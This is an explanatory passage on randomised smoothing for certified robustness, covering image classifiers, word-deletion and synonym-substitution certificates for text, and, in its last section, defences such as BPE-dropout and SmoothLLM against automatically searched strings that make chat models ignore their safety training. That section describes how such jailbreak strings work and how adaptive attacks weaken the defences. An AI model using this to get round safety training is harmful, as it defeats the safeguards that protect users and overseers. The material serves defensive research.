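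*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares results on CIFAR-10 with and without noise in training for three earlier smoothing methods. These methods use noise from other distributions and limit the sum of all absolute changes instead of the length of the change. At a limit of 0.5, they certified 10% to 13% of images when the network had trained without noise, about what guessing among the ten classes would give, and 56% to 70% when it had trained with noise.

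The theory predicts that training protects against the noise it includes, which is an advantage in randomised smoothing. Training with Gaussian noise makes the classifier accurate under Gaussian noise, and the majority vote over noisy copies of the input converts that average-case accuracy into a worst-case guarantee.

The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the vote classified correctly with at least the stated radius.

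| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

At radius 2.0 they certified 19%. They list σ = 0.5 for this result too, but the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is about 1.9, so the result presumably comes from σ = 1.0. The figures are based on 500 images, so they have a margin of error of a few percentage points.

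The noise-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues, which used no vote, scored 49% when an attacker could make changes of length 0.12. Smoothing certified 49% accuracy against changes of length 0.5, about four times as long, and its guarantee also covers attacks not yet invented. The two networks were also trained differently, so the vote may not account for the whole difference.

Smoothing lowers clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76% of ImageNet images right, compared with 67% for a smoothed one at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1.0. Noise at prediction time destroys information, starting with fine details. Accuracy and radius both depend on σ, so the user has to choose between high accuracy with small radii and low accuracy with large ones.

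### Limits in high dimension and for other distances

A radius of 1.0 is small for an ImageNet image, which has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1. Within that radius, an attacker can change one value from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by eight brightness levels each. If the attacker changes every value equally, each can change by only two-thirds of a level.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise is therefore poorly suited to the usual limit in image tests, which restricts each value separately. If every value may change by four levels, the total change can have a length of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ of at least 1.6, well above the noise that had already reduced accuracy to 44%. Gao and colleagues attacked noise defences with a limit of eight levels, so their changes could be as long as 12. The certificates cover much shorter changes, so the success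 of these attacks does not contradict them.

Higher resolution allows a larger certified radius, but the protection per pixel stays about the same. Cohen and colleagues point out that large images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels turns a 224-by-224 image into a 56-by-56 one and divides the noise's standard deviation by four, so the larger image can tolerate four times the σ and have four times the radius. But it also has 16 times as many pixels, so changing all of them by one level produces a change four times as large in ℓ2 norm.

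*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that Gaussian noise with equal variance in every direction can only certify a ball around the image. It also describes work on other shapes. Noise whose variance differs between directions certifies a stretched region, and Laplace or uniform noise suits limits on the sum of absolute changes to the image. The overview mentions several negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

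None of these certificates covers a rotation, a different camera angle or fog, because such changes alter pixel values by a large amount even when people hardly notice them.

### Newer certificates

Work in 2026 has concentrated on reducing the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network around each image. It reports higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times as fast. Its baselines include certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 69.8% when the absolute changes to an image sum to at most 0.5, and 29.2% when they sum to at most 3.0.

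*LipNeXt* (2026) instead limits how strongly a network can react to any change in its input, so its guarantee is certain and needs no random sampling. It criticises smoothing because up to 0.1% of certificates may be false, a rate it describes as too high when security is critical, and because each image needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network. It also notes that using a diffusion model to remove noise from an image before classification has improved smoothing's results.

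Smoothing's main advantage is still that it works with any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) stresses that the certificate depends only on the vote shares, so nobody has to analyse the network. This is useful for large networks whose internal behaviour is too complex for most other kinds of proof.

### Votes over deleted or substituted words

A vote can also certify a text classifier. Gaussian noise can't be added directly to words, but the program can create random versions of a text by blanking out words instead. For example, it might keep 5 random words of a 50-word text, blank out the rest, and classify the result. It repeats this many times and takes a vote.

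An attacker who replaces r words can influence only the copies that keep at least one of them. All other copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. With n words of which the program keeps k, the share of copies that the attacker can influence is

1 − C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n. No class can gain or lose more than this share of the votes. If the winning class had 95% of them, it keeps its majority as long as the share is below 45%. For five replaced words the share is 42%, and for six it is 49%, so the certificate covers any five replacements anywhere in the text.

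The number of words kept has the same role as σ. If the program keeps 25 of the 50 words, even one replacement can influence half of the copies, and no certificate is possible. Keeping five words gives a strong guarantee but requires a model that can classify a text from a tenth of its words. That may work for identifying a topic, since many words in a text are related to it, but it would often fail when the answer depends on a single "not". As with images, the model has to train on such incomplete texts.

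Random substitution can defend a text classifier against an attacker who may only replace words with synonyms. The defence replaces each word with a random choice from a fixed list of similar words, and the classifier takes a vote over many such random versions. If the attacker swaps a word for another with exactly the same list, the random versions don't change, so the attack has no effect. If the two lists have ten words each and share eight, at most 20% of the versions can differ. For r such swaps, the limit is 1 − 0.8^r, which is 36% for two and 49% for three. A label with 95% of the votes is therefore safe against two swaps, because it keeps at least 59%.

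This keeps far more of the meaning than deletion does, but the guarantee covers only words on the lists, so it doesn't cover typos.

### Random changes to prompts for chat models

Random segmentation at prediction time protects against a different problem from random segmentation in training. If an attacker can choose only the segmentation, the operator can remove the attack without randomness by turning the tokens back into text and applying the ordinary tokeniser, which restores the canonical segmentation.

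Random resegmentation is more useful when the attacker writes the text itself. Some attacks on chat models search automatically for a string of characters that makes the model ignore its safety training. The search works with the exact tokens the model receives, so the string may lose its effect if the tokeniser splits it differently. In 2023 Neel Jain and co-authors tested BPE-dropout on incoming prompts as a defence and found that it made such strings less effective. The defence also makes the model perform slightly worse on ordinary prompts, because even strong models do slightly worse on random segmentations.

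SmoothLLM, also from 2023, instead makes several copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and collects the model's responses. It then checks whether most of the responses are refusals and returns one that agrees with the majority. The first tests again showed a large drop in successful attacks. The defence requires one run of the model per copy and adds typos to every harmless prompt.

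A majority vote makes the more common outcome even more likely. If random changes spoil an attack in 70% of the copies, a majority vote over 11 copies stops it 92% of the time. If they spoil it in only 30%, the vote stops it just 8% of the time, compared with 30% for a single copy. Unlike the word certificates, this calculation guarantees nothing, because the operator doesn't know the percentage for an attack that hasn't happened yet.

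Adaptive attacks have generally found defences of this kind much weaker than their first tests suggested.
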